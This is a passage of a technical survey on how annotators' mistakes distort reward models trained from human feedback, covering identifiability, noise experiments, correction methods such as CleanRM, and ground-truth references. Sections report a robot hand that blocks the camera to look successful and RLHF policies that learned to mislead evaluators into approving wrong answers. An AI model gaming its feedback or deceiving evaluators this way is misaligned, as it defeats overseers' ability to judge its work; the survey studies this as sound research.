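feedback = Σ (believed amount of feature × liking)

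In the robot hand example, suppose the annotator assigns a value of 1 to the feature "grasped the object" and 0 to "blocked the view". A real grasp and a blocked view both get a score of 1, because the annotator believes the hand grasped the object in both cases. An ordinary algorithm would therefore assign the same value to blocking the view as to grasping. An algorithm that accounts for the annotator's false belief attributes both scores to grasping.

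The algorithm still can't determine the value of blocking the view, because the annotator has never knowingly judged it and any value would fit the feedback. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and prove that it disappears if the annotator's beliefs, taken over everything they are shown, cover all the combinations of features that can occur. Here, showing the annotator one blocked view from a side camera would be enough. The annotator would recognise it and score it 0, and the algorithm could then work out the value of every run, including those that still fool the annotator from the original camera.

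This requires the developer to know which features matter to annotators, which features each run has, and what annotators believe about it. For the ocean answer, the developer would have to know that it is false and that annotators thought it was true. Lang and Forré acknowledge that such exact knowledge is unrealistic. They show that a broader model of beliefs can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained networks, but their work is theoretical and they have not tested the idea.

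### Can behaviour reveal people's errors as well as their preferences?

Each of these corrections needs some knowledge of h, such as the rate of random mistakes, the length bonus or the annotators' beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an algorithm cannot learn both h and r* from the same choices without further assumptions.

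They represent a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Someone who picks the Rayleigh answer may want good explanations and choose rationally. They may also want bad explanations and be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing what they want least. For pairwise choices, the ambiguity looks like this:

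P(first preferred) = σ(β(r₁ − r₂))

Setting β = 1 with rewards r gives the same probabilities as setting β = −1 with rewards −r. The person might also have no preferences and be built to make these choices. Any reward function is compatible with any pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the rational and anti-rational explanations make the same prediction in all of them.

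When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The anti-rational explanation is almost as simple as the rational one because it adds only two minus signs. The explanation without preferences is close to the simplest possible because it only has to describe the behaviour.

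A realistic explanation of human behaviour would need to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the wrong explanations.

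The point about minus signs is proven for any programming language in which reversing a planner and a reward takes little code, but the claim that realistic explanations are more complex is only a conjecture. The paper supports it with examples and the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning what people want. People judge one another's preferences and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. They must therefore share normative assumptions, the paper's term for assumptions about what people want and what counts as rational that observation alone can't supply.

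RLHF already relies on one such assumption, that annotators usually pick the better answer when the developer asks them to, which makes β positive. This rules out the anti-rational annotator, but it doesn't distinguish an annotator who values length from one who is misled by it. Telling them apart would take a more detailed assumption about h.

Some algorithms for inferring preferences use psychological models of human biases, such as the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews these algorithms. Other algorithms try to learn the biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 by learning the biases and the reward in separate steps, but reported considerable practical difficulties.

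### How wrong can the assumptions be?

No model of h will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in r̂. For pairwise choices, some errors do no harm. If annotators are twice as consistent as the algorithm assumes, r̂ doubles every difference in reward. This doesn't change the order of the rewards, and its effect on policy training is the same as halving the KL penalty λ.

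Other small errors have much larger effects. Suppose annotators press the wrong button on 1% of pairs and the algorithm doesn't allow for it. It then estimates a true gap of 10 as 4.6, because an answer that should almost never win now wins one comparison in a hundred.

This can change which policy looks best. Suppose a safe answer is worth 0, a slightly better one 1 and a disastrous one −10, and annotators compare each of the other two only with the safe answer. A policy that gives the better answer 85% of the time and the disastrous one 15% of the time has an average true reward of −0.65, which is worse than always giving the safe answer. Its average under the learned scores is +0.14, so training would favour the risky policy even though r̂ ranks all three answers correctly.

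Most of the theory on this question concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a worst-case result for people choosing from a continuous range of actions. For any dataset and any assumed model of human behaviour, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half of the largest possible.

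The proof uses a contrived person, who in the paper's illustration picks a number between 0 and 1. The person behaves as the model assumes unless the reward parameter is below 0.001, in which case they are vastly more likely to pick from a tiny band around the one number in the dataset. If the band is narrow enough, this hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but it completely changes what we can infer about the reward from the recorded choice.

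Hong and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. If a condition called strong log-concavity holds, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the assumed model, where c is a constant. Halving that divergence therefore halves the bound. Roughly, the condition means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. The paper gives a simple navigation task in which the condition fails.

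In experiments, small errors in the assumed model of human behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. One simulated person underestimated how often they would slip on the way to a distant goal, so they headed for it when stopping at a nearer one would have been wiser. An algorithm that assumes the person's beliefs are accurate overestimates the distant goal's reward. Another experiment used recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed model moved closer to the players' actual behaviour, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate.

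Knowing what type of error people make may matter more than knowing its size. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that inference went badly wrong when the algorithm assumed random noise but the simulated person was short-sighted. When it assumed the right type of irrationality but the wrong degree, it often did much better than when it assumed random noise.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse the three most common models of behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning and find that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

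The analyses disagree partly because they differ in how much must be inferred from the data. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data, and in their experiments the unknown was a single number, such as the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow many reward functions to fit the same behaviour. A reward model for language has very many parameters and no guarantee of log-concavity, so Hong and colleagues' optimistic result is weak reassurance for RLHF.

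The pessimistic result doesn't transfer directly either, since it concerns demonstrations. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* introduces Skalse's wider programme to give reward learning a theoretical foundation, which includes such questions. An earlier paper in the programme, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), investigates the exact conditions under which each model of behaviour is robust to errors. Later work measures the size of the resulting error with STARC, a family of distances between reward functions. So far, these results cover demonstrations far more thoroughly than the pairwise choices that RLHF depends on.

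## How much do labelling errors damage the learned reward model?

Researchers can measure the effect of labelling errors by adding them on purpose. They corrupt a known share of the preference labels, train a reward model on the result, and test it on labels they did not corrupt.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, did this with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people compared two answers on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their reward model learned from the grades themselves, not just from which answer won. It extends the Bradley-Terry formula with a threshold ζ for each level. For the positive levels:

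P(label is k or higher) = σ(r̂₁ − r̂₂ − ζₖ)

If the threshold for +2 is 1.5 and the first answer scores 2 points above the second, the annotator gives a label of +2 or +3 with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. The algorithm learns the thresholds together with the scores.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on labels with two kinds of noise. Random noise replaced a label with one of the seven levels, drawn uniformly at random. Shift noise moved a label one level up or down with equal probability. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two public sets of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better.

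| Labels corrupted | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, random | RewardBench, shifted | RM-Bench, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 65.4 | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 80.4 | 65.5 | 82.8 | 67.3 |
| 50% | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.9 | 66.9 |
| 75% | 72.2 | 59.7 | 80.8 | 65.5 |
| 100% | 53.2 | 45.2 | 84.6 | 64.7 |

The random noise reverses fewer labels than it replaces, because a random replacement often points the same way as the original label. When a clear preference is replaced, it has a 3 in 7 chance of changing direction and a 1 in 7 chance of becoming a tie. Corrupting 25% of the labels therefore reverses only about 11% of the clear preferences. At 75% corruption, about 57% of the clear preferences still point the right way and 32% point the wrong way. At 100%, the labels carry no information and the reward model is close to guessing.

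At 25% random noise, accuracy matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance at this noise level matches the baseline. It is hard to tell how much that fall means, because the results have no margins of error and the shifted-label results vary by almost as much with no clear pattern. Results for single categories are even less reliable. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs fell from 80.4% to 61.9% when half the labels were random, yet it was 66.8% when all the labels were random and there was nothing to learn.

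The shift noise is equally likely to move each label up or down, so the errors have no consistent direction. The paper nevertheless calls this noise "systematic" and uses it to represent annotators who consistently overstate or understate their preferences. A shift also never reverses a clear preference, since a label of +1 can become 0 or +2 but not −1. Shifting every label did almost no harm, but for these reasons that result doesn't show how much harm a systematic bias, such as a preference for longer answers, would do.

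### Separating the annotators' errors from the algorithm's

A reward model can be wrong because its training labels were bad or because the training algorithm learned badly from good labels. An evaluator can separate these two causes by training one reward model on clean labels and another on noisy labels, then testing each against both clean and noisy labels.

Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of all pairs. In one version of the example, the mistakes are random flips, equally likely in every pair. In the other, the worse answer in a quarter of the pairs is longer because of padding, and annotators pick it 80% of the time but make no other mistakes. Suppose also that A works perfectly, in the sense that it always learns which answer annotators choose more often in each sort of pair. The accuracies would be:

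| Training labels | Test labels | Random flips | Errors favouring length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy | Clean | 100% | 75% |
| Clean | Noisy | 80% | 80% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 80% | 95% |

Training and testing on clean labels isolates the learning algorithm. If A scores below 100%, it made errors despite correct labels, perhaps because it had too little data or a poor training objective. A scores 100% in the table only because the example assumes that A is perfect.

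To measure the damage that labelling errors did to r̂, we compare training on clean labels with training on noisy ones, using the clean test for both. Here the damage is zero for random flips and 25 points for errors favouring length, although the error rate is 20% in both cases.

If the training labels stay clean and only the test labels are noisy, the reward model is still perfect. Its measured accuracy falls by 20 points because of errors in those labels.

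Developers with only one source of labels have to both train and test the reward model on noisy labels. With random flips, the measured accuracy is 20 points too low. With errors that favour length, the damaged reward model scores 95% on the noisy test and the perfect one scores 80%, so a developer comparing the two would keep the damaged one.

Afsharrad and colleagues measured the two combinations with a clean test. On RewardBench, the shortfall without added noise was 15.7 points, and making half the labels random added another 8.6. We can't attribute all of the 15.7 points to A, because people wrote the original HelpSteer2 labels and the "clean" training data already contained some of their mistakes. They may also have had different standards from whoever labelled the test pairs.

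### Errors in learning when the labels are taken as true

A reward model can disagree even with the labels it was trained on. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a reward model with 435 million parameters from the open-source project OpenAssistant. They compared the model before and after training on 160,800 answer pairs from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, treating the annotators' choices as the truth. Agreement with those choices rose from 57% to 74%. The trained model still ordered 26% of all pairs wrongly, including 18% that it had also ordered wrongly before training and 8% that it had previously ordered correctly.

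If the labels are correct, the learning algorithm causes all of these errors. To check the labels, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo which answer in each pair was more helpful or harmless. It reported no difference in 73% of the pairs. Where it did have a preference, it agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched their labels both before and after training. It agreed with them on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model contradicted their labels both times, agreeing with the reward model on the rest.

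Some of the 26% may therefore be annotators' mistakes that the reward model did not copy. A network large enough to memorise every label, including the wrong ones, would score 100% on this test. But GPT-4 Turbo is also an imperfect reference, because it may share the reward model's misconceptions. Revel and colleagues suspect that the two represent helpfulness and harmlessness in similar ways.

They also had a language model reword a 1% sample of the pairs without changing the meaning. Agreement fell by 3 points, and the odds that the reward model would switch to rejecting the chosen answer were 13% higher when the rewording made that answer less positive in tone. This looks like a learning error, because tone should hardly matter to which answer is more helpful, but the reward model could have learned to favour a positive tone from annotators who like cheerful answers.

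Software that looks for mislabelled data has the same problem. One such program, Cleanlab, compares labels with a trained model's predictions, so it also flags correct labels that the model has difficulty predicting. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five preference datasets. It flagged 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and 48% in SHP, but between 1.4% and 6.1% in the other three. The 48% rate probably reflects the difficulty of predicting SHP's labels as much as it reflects annotators' mistakes.

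Simulated annotators avoid this uncertainty because the researcher knows which labels are wrong. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) labelled answers using a gold reward model, a fixed reward model that stands in for r*. Six language models generated the answers to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Sun, Shen and Ton ran more than 12,000 experiments, varying the learning algorithm, the amount of data and the error rate.

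They point out that reward modelling asks much more of the Bradley-Terry model than ranking players does. In one public ranking of 130 chatbots, each chatbot took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward-model training, an answer typically appears in only one, and the reward model must also score answers that appear in none. Their analysis also shows that one-sided comparisons make the size of a score gap hard to learn. The gap is the log of the odds, so a small error in the estimated probability of choosing one answer becomes an error in the gap that is larger by a factor of about:

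1 / (p(1 − p))

This factor is 4 when annotators split evenly and about 101 when they choose the same answer 99% of the time.

Pairs of nearly equal answers also cause problems. When Sun and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt and trained reward models on pairs of the two middle-ranked ones, the models often failed to improve on the base model's answers. Comparing answers to different prompts helped a great deal in this case. But the simulated annotators made more mistakes when the true gap between two answers was small, so these pairs had worse labels as well as less variety.

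The main comparison was between the Bradley-Terry objective and plain classification. The classifier splits each pair into two examples, one winner and one loser, and learns to predict whether an answer wins. Its raw output, before conversion to a probability, serves as the reward. For the sky question, it would learn that the Rayleigh answer won and the vague answer lost, without using the fact that they were compared with each other.

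The researchers varied the share of wrong labels from about 5% to 38% and trained each reward model on 40,000 comparisons. They used each model to pick the best of 500 answers, then scored that answer with the gold reward model. Bradley-Terry did better than the classifier when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Above that, the classifier did better, and its score fell less as errors increased. Every condition had some wrong labels, so the experiment does not show how either algorithm does with perfect labels. The experiment measured the quality of the chosen answer, so ranking the same reward models by pairwise accuracy could give a different result.

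Still, the result makes it harder to separate the error due to h from the error due to A. The gap between clean and noisy training measures how much labelling errors damage a particular algorithm, and the same labels might damage another algorithm more or less. Even in the example with errors favouring length, the loss of 25 points assumes an algorithm that treats the majority's choice as correct.

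### CleanRM: correcting the loss with a few clean labels

If a developer knew how often annotators made each kind of mistake, the training algorithm could allow for those mistakes. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates these rates separately for every answer. It learns from a single positive or negative label on each answer, such as a like, because users give these more readily than comparisons between pairs of answers.

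Two error rates describe the noise for an answer x:

μ(x) = P(negative label | the answer is good)

ν(x) = P(positive label | the answer is bad)

Noisy labels cannot reveal these rates, however many there are. Suppose 70% of the labels on a certain sort of answer are positive. Perhaps 70% of the answers are good and annotators never err. Perhaps all of them are good and annotators miss 30%. Or perhaps half are good and annotators recognise all of these but also approve 40% of the bad ones. If p is the share of good answers, the labels give a single equation with three unknowns:

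share of positive labels = (1 − μ)p + ν(1 − p)

Collecting more noisy labels would only measure the left-hand side more precisely. A few reliable labels on similar answers give information about p. If experts find that half of such answers are good, that rules out the first two explanations. Some ambiguity remains, because annotators who miss 10% of the good answers and approve 50% of the bad ones would also produce 70% positive labels. To rule out such alternatives, the proof that the estimated rates converge to the true ones requires a further assumption about the true preferences.

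CleanRM begins by training a small network to guess μ and ν for each answer. It uses the guesses to undo the noise on average, with positive labels counted as 1 and negative ones as 0:

recovered label = (label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, a positive label becomes 1.5 and a negative one becomes −0.17. A good answer gets a positive label 70% of the time, so its recovered label averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or 1. For a bad answer, the average is 0.

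The next step compares the recovered labels with the clean ones using optimal transport, which measures how far apart two collections are by the smallest total penalty for turning one into the other. The penalty for matching a recovered label to a clean one is larger if the labels differ or if the answers differ in meaning. Training adjusts the network's estimates to reduce the total penalty. For example, if annotators approve many padded answers and the clean labels reject similar ones, the network can lower the penalty by raising ν for padded answers. Without the penalty for differences in meaning, the network could match the overall share of good answers while getting individual ones wrong.

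Finally, the reward model trains on the noisy labels with a corrected loss. L₁ is the ordinary loss if the answer counts as good and L₀ the loss if it counts as bad:

loss for a positive label = [(1 − ν)L₁ − μL₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

loss for a negative label = [(1 − μ)L₀ − νL₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

With the same rates as before, a positive label gives 1.5L₁ − 0.5L₀ and a negative one gives 1.17L₀ − 0.17L₁. When these are averaged over the labels a good answer would receive, the L₀ terms cancel and exactly L₁ remains, as if the label had been correct. This works only if μ + ν is below 1 and the estimated rates are right. As the sum approaches 1, the denominator approaches 0 and individual labels get very large weights.

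Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest. The probability of a flip varied by answer and depended on the score from another reward model. The test labels were clean. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
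|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Much of the gain comes from estimating a rate for each answer. CleanRM had the highest R² of all the methods tested, although several rivals had a lower average absolute error. Safety scores also improved when the researchers trained policies on its rewards. On UltraFeedback, R² stayed above 0.47 with a fifth of the clean labels and an error rate of 20%. The experiment did not include a reward model trained entirely on clean labels, so it is unknown how much of the damage CleanRM repaired.

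SelectiveRM, Pan and colleagues' method from the earlier optimal-transport paper, uses no clean labels. Instead, it assumes that correct labels are more consistent across similar answers than wrong ones. It therefore matches only a set fraction of the training labels to the reward model's predictions and ignores those that fit worst with the predictions for similar answers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail when the labelling errors follow a systematic pattern. If annotators approve nearly every padded answer, for example, the rare correct rejections look like errors.

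CleanRM could in principle correct such a bias, since ν can be higher for padded answers, but only if the clean labels don't have the same bias. The paper suggests getting clean labels from expert audits or repeated annotation, but repeated annotation does not remove a bias that the annotators share.

### Do random flips resemble annotators' mistakes?

The simplest noise experiments flip every label with the same probability, but real annotators find some pairs much harder than others. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM, and hardly anyone would prefer an answer that moves it to 2 PM. But if one answer gives practical help and another gives sympathy, annotators may well disagree, and it is debatable whether the minority has made a mistake.

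In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested whether this difference matters. They simulated annotators with a gold reward model and compared three types of labelling error: uniform flips, errors that were more likely when the two answers were close in quality, and errors from adding a random amount to each answer's score. For each type, they varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 50% on a summarisation task and a dialogue task.

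All three types of noise did about the same harm at the same error rate, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate matters but the type does not. Below 30% wrong labels, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the trained policy's win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained policy won more than half of the comparisons. However, they trained the policies with DPO, so they had no separate reward model to test for accuracy.

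Their conclusion holds only for the types of labelling error they tested, none of which favours a feature such as length. Errors favouring length would break the pattern, as they did in the earlier example.

Uniform flips are therefore a reasonable way to simulate errors from inattention and close calls, at least for measuring how much a given amount of noise hurts an algorithm that doesn't try to correct it. They are less suitable for testing correction methods. A method that assumes a single error rate would do very well on uniform flips, but in the CleanRM experiment it recovered less than the method with a separate rate for each answer. Uniform flips are also almost useless for estimating the damage from biases that annotators share.

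An overall error rate also doesn't show what kind of mistakes annotators make. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that crowd workers' preferences are wrong 19% to 37% of the time on one set of questions. Those errors could be spread evenly or concentrated on long or flattering answers. A developer could find out by having experts relabel a random sample of pairs and checking whether the original labels tend to favour the longer or more flattering answer where the experts disagree with them. Researchers could then reproduce the pattern of the errors in noise experiments, as well as their number.

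## Where can the ground truth come from, and what if it is unreliable too?

The noise experiments needed clean labels to test against. Outside such experiments, an evaluator has to choose a substitute for r*, and each has its own weaknesses. The table compares five of them.

| Reference | What it makes measurable | What it assumes | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed reward in a simulated task | Exact errors and regret | Real preferences resemble the programmed rule | Which mistakes real annotators make |
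| Gold reward model | Agreement on any number of new answers | The gold model scores answers much as people would | Mistakes that the gold model makes too |
| Checkable correctness | How often a wrong answer outscores a right one | The tests or answer key are complete | Qualities such as clarity and tact |
| Expert or better-informed labels | Errors that come from haste or ignorance | Time and knowledge remove those errors | Biases that experts share with everyone else |
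| Pooled votes of many annotators | The majority's choice and the size of the minority | Annotators make mistakes independently | Mistakes that most annotators make |

### Programmed rewards and gold reward models

A programmed reward gives the researcher the most control. In a synthetic experiment in *ABC-Align* (2026), each answer is a list of 20 random numbers, and the programmed reward r* is a weighted sum of them. Simulated annotators add a random amount to the difference between two answers before choosing, while a "teacher" labels pairs using slightly wrong weights. The researchers can therefore vary random noise and systematic bias separately and count the wrong labels that each produces.

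Such results apply to people only if the simulated mistakes resemble real ones. The paper says the noise makes roughly 30% of pairs ambiguous and calls this a realistic level of disagreement. But with these settings, the gap between two answers is typically about 12 times as large as the noise, so the noise reverses only about 2.5% of labels. Two annotators simulated this way would agree about 96% of the time, far more often than real annotators do.

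For open-ended text, researchers often use a gold reward model instead. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. A language model wrote pairs of answers, and the gold reward model marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept another 10,000 for testing.

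The gold model can score any new answer almost for free. In one experiment, the researchers sampled up to 60,000 answers to a prompt and checked how good the proxy's top-scoring answer was, which would have been far too expensive with human judges. The labels also contain no mistakes, because the answer with the higher gold score is always labelled as better. Any difference between the proxy and the gold model therefore comes from the learning algorithm, the limited data or the proxy's size, not from h.

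The method's weakness is that the gold model may have the same blind spots as the proxy. Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models may be substantially correlated. Their gold and proxy models all used the GPT-3 architecture and had presumably learned from much the same text before being trained to score answers. Suppose neither model detects that the ocean answer about the sky is false. The gold model scores it higher because it is fluent, the proxy learns to do the same, and the test counts their agreement as a success.

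A gold model built from a network similar to the proxy's may also share its errors on answers unlike any in the training data, where the proxy has to extrapolate. Heavy optimisation favours such answers, so the experiment may understate how far the proxy departs from human preferences on the answers that matter most.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers generally choose a gold model much larger than the proxy, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for the proxy to capture. But a larger model can still learn the same misconceptions as the proxy from its training text, and it inherits biases from the people whose labels trained it. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their set-up is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. An evaluator could check for both problems by asking experts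 to judge a sample of pairs on which the proxy and the gold model agree.

### Answer keys and better-informed judges

For some tasks, the reference doesn't have to depend on anyone's preferences. A computer can run a program and check its output, or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used APPS, a programming dataset with an average of 34 tests per problem, and counted a program as correct only if it passed them all. An incomplete set of tests would let some faulty programs through, and a program can pass every test and still be hard to read. Two correct programs also tie, so this reference can only test a reward model on pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong.

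Their other task was QuALITY, which asks questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. Its answer key also comes from people, but they were in a better position than ordinary annotators because three to five of them judged each question without a time limit. This key can reveal mistakes that people make because they are in a hurry, but not a misreading that careful readers share.

Wen and colleagues used these references to test whether training on human approval makes a policy better or only more convincing. They trained one language model for each task with PPO. On the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Its reward came either from a reward model trained on judgements of such arguments or from a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. On the programming task, the model earned a reward if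 its program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators rely on a few simple tests of their own.

New evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and they earned more money for correct judgements. The false approval rates in the table cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

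| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. But the trained policy's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Training on the reference itself improved correctness, and the policy's mistakes misled people far less often.

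Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training set-up (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code cut the stories so short that GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the reading questions impossible to answer. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. The policy could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognise it, so the policy could learn little except how to sound convincing.

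They reran the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full stories. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two cases. In programming, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. However, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the LessWrong version of the critique, says they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

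The LessWrong version also includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that many companies cut long inputs to save computing power. The researchers also say they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check a long text.

The measurements of human judgement still hold despite the critique. People approved more of the wrong answers after training, and anyone using their approval as the ground truth would have concluded that the policy had improved. The critique does cast doubt on how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a competent developer would normally give the reward model the text it needs. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some further evidence. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a 48% increase, while misleading language such as unverified claims and empty rhetoric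 also became more common.

### How unreliable are ordinary labels?

Most preference data comes with neither an answer key nor an untimed expert, so evaluators usually test reward models on ordinary annotators' choices. Suppose that each test label is wrong with probability e, whatever the pair and whatever the reward model prefers. A reward model with true accuracy a can match the label in two ways. Both can be right, with probability a(1 − e), or both can be wrong, with probability (1 − a)e. In a choice between two answers, two wrong choices are the same choice, so they count as a match:

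observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a = 0.85 and e = 0.25, the observed accuracy is 0.6375 + 0.0375, or 67.5%. Even a perfect reward model would score only 75%, so improving the true accuracy from 85% to 100% would raise the observed accuracy by 7.5 points.

Evaluators rarely know e, but they can measure how often two annotators agree. If both have the same error rate and make mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

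agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

For e = 0.25, this gives 62.5%, close to a reported rate. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and 72.6% among the labellers who produced OpenAI's training data. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports 56% agreement about which of two arguments is more persuasive. The next table solves the formula for e in each case.

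| Annotators | Agreement | Implied error rate | Score of a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56% | 33% | 67% |
| Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers | 63% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI's labellers | 72.6% | 16% | 84% |
| *TaP* | about 80% | 11% | 89% |

These error rates are rough. The formula ignores ties, which the *TaP* annotators could declare. Anthropic's figure is the agreement between researchers and crowd workers, two groups that may make mistakes at different rates. If the researchers never made a mistake, the crowd workers would have to be wrong 37% of the time to produce the same agreement.

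By the same formulas, a model agrees with people more often than they agree with each other whenever its true accuracy is higher than a single annotator's, 1 − e. With e = 0.25, the reward model that is right 85% of the time matches an annotator on 67.5% of pairs, while two annotators match each other on 62.5%.

### Correcting the score for random errors

If the error rate is known, we can solve the first formula for the true accuracy:

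a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

An observed accuracy of 0.675 gives (0.675 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.85, the correct value. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) applies the same principle to checking whether a model's predicted probabilities are accurate. It inverts each annotator's known error rates to get corrected labels that are right on average.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of the observed accuracy is √(0.675 × 0.325 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. Dividing by 1 − 2e doubles this to about 3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 91%. With clean labels, the standard error would be only 1.1 points. The evaluator would need nearly 6,900 pairs with noisy labels to match that precision.

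A mistake about e can distort the corrected accuracy more than chance does. The corrected accuracy is 79% if the evaluator believes that e is 0.20, but 94% if the evaluator believes that it is 0.30. The labels alone may not reveal e. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* points out that the frequency of each response mixes annotators' errors with the true proportions and need not reveal either. For example, if the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, annotators will choose the first answer half of the time, whether e is 0 or 0.4.

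Random errors shrink the measured differences in accuracy between reward models but don't change their order. Someone who only wants to know which of two reward models is better therefore needs more pairs, not the correction.

The correction also assumes that annotators are equally likely to be wrong on every pair, but some pairs are harder than others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) adds that some annotators are less reliable than others, and that the same annotator's reliability may vary from day to day.

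Uneven annotator error can make the corrected score meaningless. Suppose that annotators never err on the easy half of the pairs and toss a coin on the hard half, for an average error rate of 25%. A reward model that gets all the easy pairs right will score about 75% whatever it does on the hard ones, because a coin toss matches any choice half the time. The correction then gives an accuracy of 100%, but the true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

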